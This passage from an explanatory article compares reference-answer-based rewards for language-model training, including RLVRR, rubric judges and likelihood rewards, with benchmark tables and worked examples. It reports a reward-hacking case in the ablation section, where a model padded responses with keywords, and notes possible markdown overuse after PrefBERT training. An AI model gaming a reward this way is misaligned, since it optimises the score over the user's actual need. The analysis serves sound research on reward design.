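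PrefBERT doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't detect when a reference answer misses part of the request. It also needs ratings, which similarity measures were meant to avoid, and it can learn the raters' habits. Markdown use rose from 29 to 81 per cent after training with PrefBERT but fell after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The annotators often found the structured responses easier to read, so the increase may partly be a real improvement, but the trained model may also be using markdown where it isn't needed.

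### Checking key terms and format separately

A reward can also ignore most of the reference answer's words. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RLVRR. Before training, a language model lists the key points that a good response should address. For each point, it extracts keywords of one or two words from the reference answer. These keywords make up about 15 per cent of the answer on average.

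During training, a program lists the keywords that appear in the reference answer and in the response, keeping their order and any repetitions. For key point $m$, call these lists $K^*_m$ and $K_m$. The content reward averages over the $M$ key points:

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K^*_m, K_m)}{\max(|K^*_m|, |K_m|)}$$

Here LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the quantity used in ROUGE-L, and the bars give the length of a list.

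Suppose the keywords for the drug answer are "not safe" and "children". The false response, "The drug is safe for children", contains only one of them, "children", and scores 1/2. The correct response, "Children should avoid this medicine", also scores 1/2 if matching ignores capitalisation. This improves on word F1, which strongly favoured the false response, but the reward still doesn't distinguish the correct response from the false one. If the language model had extracted "safe" instead of "not safe", the false response would score 1.

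The style reward comes from three to six short programs, which a language model writes for each reference answer. They check features such as length, number of paragraphs and use of markdown, and each has a weight. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, using GPT-4o-mini's answers as references. The table gives the average over AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and two tests of following precise instructions (IFEval and FollowBench). It includes a rubric judge and a likelihood reward, which are both described later.

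| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| SFT, 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, likelihood reward (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

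RLVRR beat the learned reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points, although that model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. RLVRR beat SFT with ten times as many answers by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, and with Qwen2.5-3B that SFT run did better on AlpacaEval. But it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4, while RLVRR raised the score slightly, to 67.9.

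BLEU did much worse in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues than in those by Chang and colleagues. One reason may be that Jiang's team sampled prompts at random, while Chang's team chose those with the lowest initial BLEU scores.

LLM judges score most of these benchmarks, but programs check the answers on IFEval. RLVRR beat the reward model there too, by 4.9 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 1.7 with Llama.

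The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time, using Qwen2.5-3B.

| Change | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1 |
| One reference answer per prompt instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords extracted without listing key points first | 30.2 |
| Equal weights for the style checks | 29.9 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen by TF-IDF, which favours distinctive words | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
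| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition | 17.8 |

The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. When the content reward was only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long responses to include as many of them as possible. The full formula makes this harder, because repeating a keyword lengthens $K_m$ and lowers the score. A response that uses "children" ten times and omits "not safe" would score 1/10 instead of 1/2.

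Training with random keywords, drawn after removing common words such as "the", still achieved 81 per cent of the full method's gain over the starting model. Choosing the right keywords therefore matters less than the method's design might suggest. Random words from a good answer probably cover enough of its subject matter to distinguish a real attempt from a failed one.

The experiment also tested whether training on reference answers makes a model's responses more alike. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used Self-BLEU to measure how much they overlapped, with lower scores meaning more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0 and the learned reward model 23.9, so rewarding the reference answer's keywords did not noticeably reduce variety.

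RLVRR added only 0.7 per cent to training time compared with a random reward, while the learned reward model added 8.3 per cent. Preparing the reference answers, keywords and style checks for 10,000 prompts cost about 21 US dollars.

RLVRR still rewards resemblance, but to chosen features of the reference. A response that states a key fact in different words loses content reward. Half the total reward depends on format, so a response with the right length and headings but none of the keywords would score 0.5, the same as one with every keyword but the wrong layout.

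### Rubrics written from the reference answer

A rubric turns the reference answer into a list of requirements, so a response can meet them in its own words. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when an LLM judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

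$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a particular mistake, called pitfalls, have 0.9.

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the dose in the reference answer is about 150, to avoid correcting the acidosis too quickly. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The wrong dose lowers the reward by 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent under BLEU for one wrong number in a 200-word answer, but 0.81 is still a high score for a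 response with that error.

In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives each response one rating from 1 to 10. This version did better overall and needs fewer judgements. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 judgements per prompt, while checking each criterion separately takes 120.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. All the rubric rows in the table use the single-rating version.

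| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, reference answer shown | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the judge with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. A better rubric writer can partly make up for a missing reference answer. In a separate comparison, rubrics written without a reference answer led to a score of 32.4 per cent when o3-mini wrote them and 34.2 per cent when GPT-4o did.

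The test favours rubrics because HealthBench scores responses against rubrics written by physicians, and because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gunjal and colleagues describe the advantage of rubrics over ratings with a reference answer as small but consistent.

In the later comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the rubric judge scored slightly below the learned reward model on all three starting models. Those tests covered general instructions, where requirements may be harder to list than in medicine. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, cites research in which rubrics for open-ended questions worked best when combined with automatic checks for questions with fixed answers.

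A rubric can also include requirements that the reference answer doesn't support. For one chemistry prompt, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most came from the prompt or the rubric writer's own knowledge. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word copied from the prompt that is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

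A weighted list also has the same gap as recall, because a false claim does not lower the score unless a criterion covers it. Pitfall criteria should help, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent in a separate test. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to predict which mistakes a response will contain.

Later methods write and apply the rubric differently. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares responses in pairs under an adaptable rubric instead of scoring each one against a fixed list. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) has the model combine its own attempts into a substitute reference answer, then derives yes-or-no criteria from it. This removes the need for an outside answer, but an error in the substitute can become a requirement that responses must meet.

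### Making the reference answer more probable

When a model reasons before it answers, developers can reward the reasoning for making a known answer more probable. The model writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$. The developers then insert the reference answer $y^*$ after the reasoning and calculate the probability that the model gives it:

$$r(z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_t \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

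Jiang and colleagues describe two 2025 methods, VeriFree and RLPR, that use the model's own probabilities for the reference answer in this way, without a separate program or judge to check the result.

Suppose the question is what the world population was in 2000, and the reference answer is "6.1 billion". If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, those probabilities are the likelihood rewards, and training reinforces the first. An exact-match check would sample an answer after each line of reasoning and reward it with 1 if it was "6.1 billion" and 0 otherwise. Its rewards would also average 0.8 and 0.1, but each would depend on which answer happened to be sampled.

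The reward depends on the model being trained, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[r(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,r(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + r(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The first part makes useful reasoning more probable. The second part is SFT on the reference answer, weighted more heavily when the preceding reasoning already leads to that answer.

The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so long answers tend to get very small rewards. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35, but a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Averaging the token probabilities keeps the reward at 0.9 in both cases but hides important errors. If the probability of one decisive number in a 200-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls by only 0.004.

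Jiang and colleagues note that the original experiments with VeriFree and RLPR used answers of about ten words. When they tried RLPR on open-ended prompts, it beat BLEU by 3.7 to 5.1 points but scored less than a point above SFT on 10,000 answers. It also added 6.4 per cent to training time, because the model has to process the reference answer again for every response.

The reward still depends on wording. Reasoning that leads to "6,100 million" is just as good as reasoning that leads to "6.1 billion", but it may make the exact words "6.1 billion" less probable, which lowers the reward. A high reward also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since a model that guesses 6.1 billion after a faulty argument can receive almost as high a reward as one that works it out.
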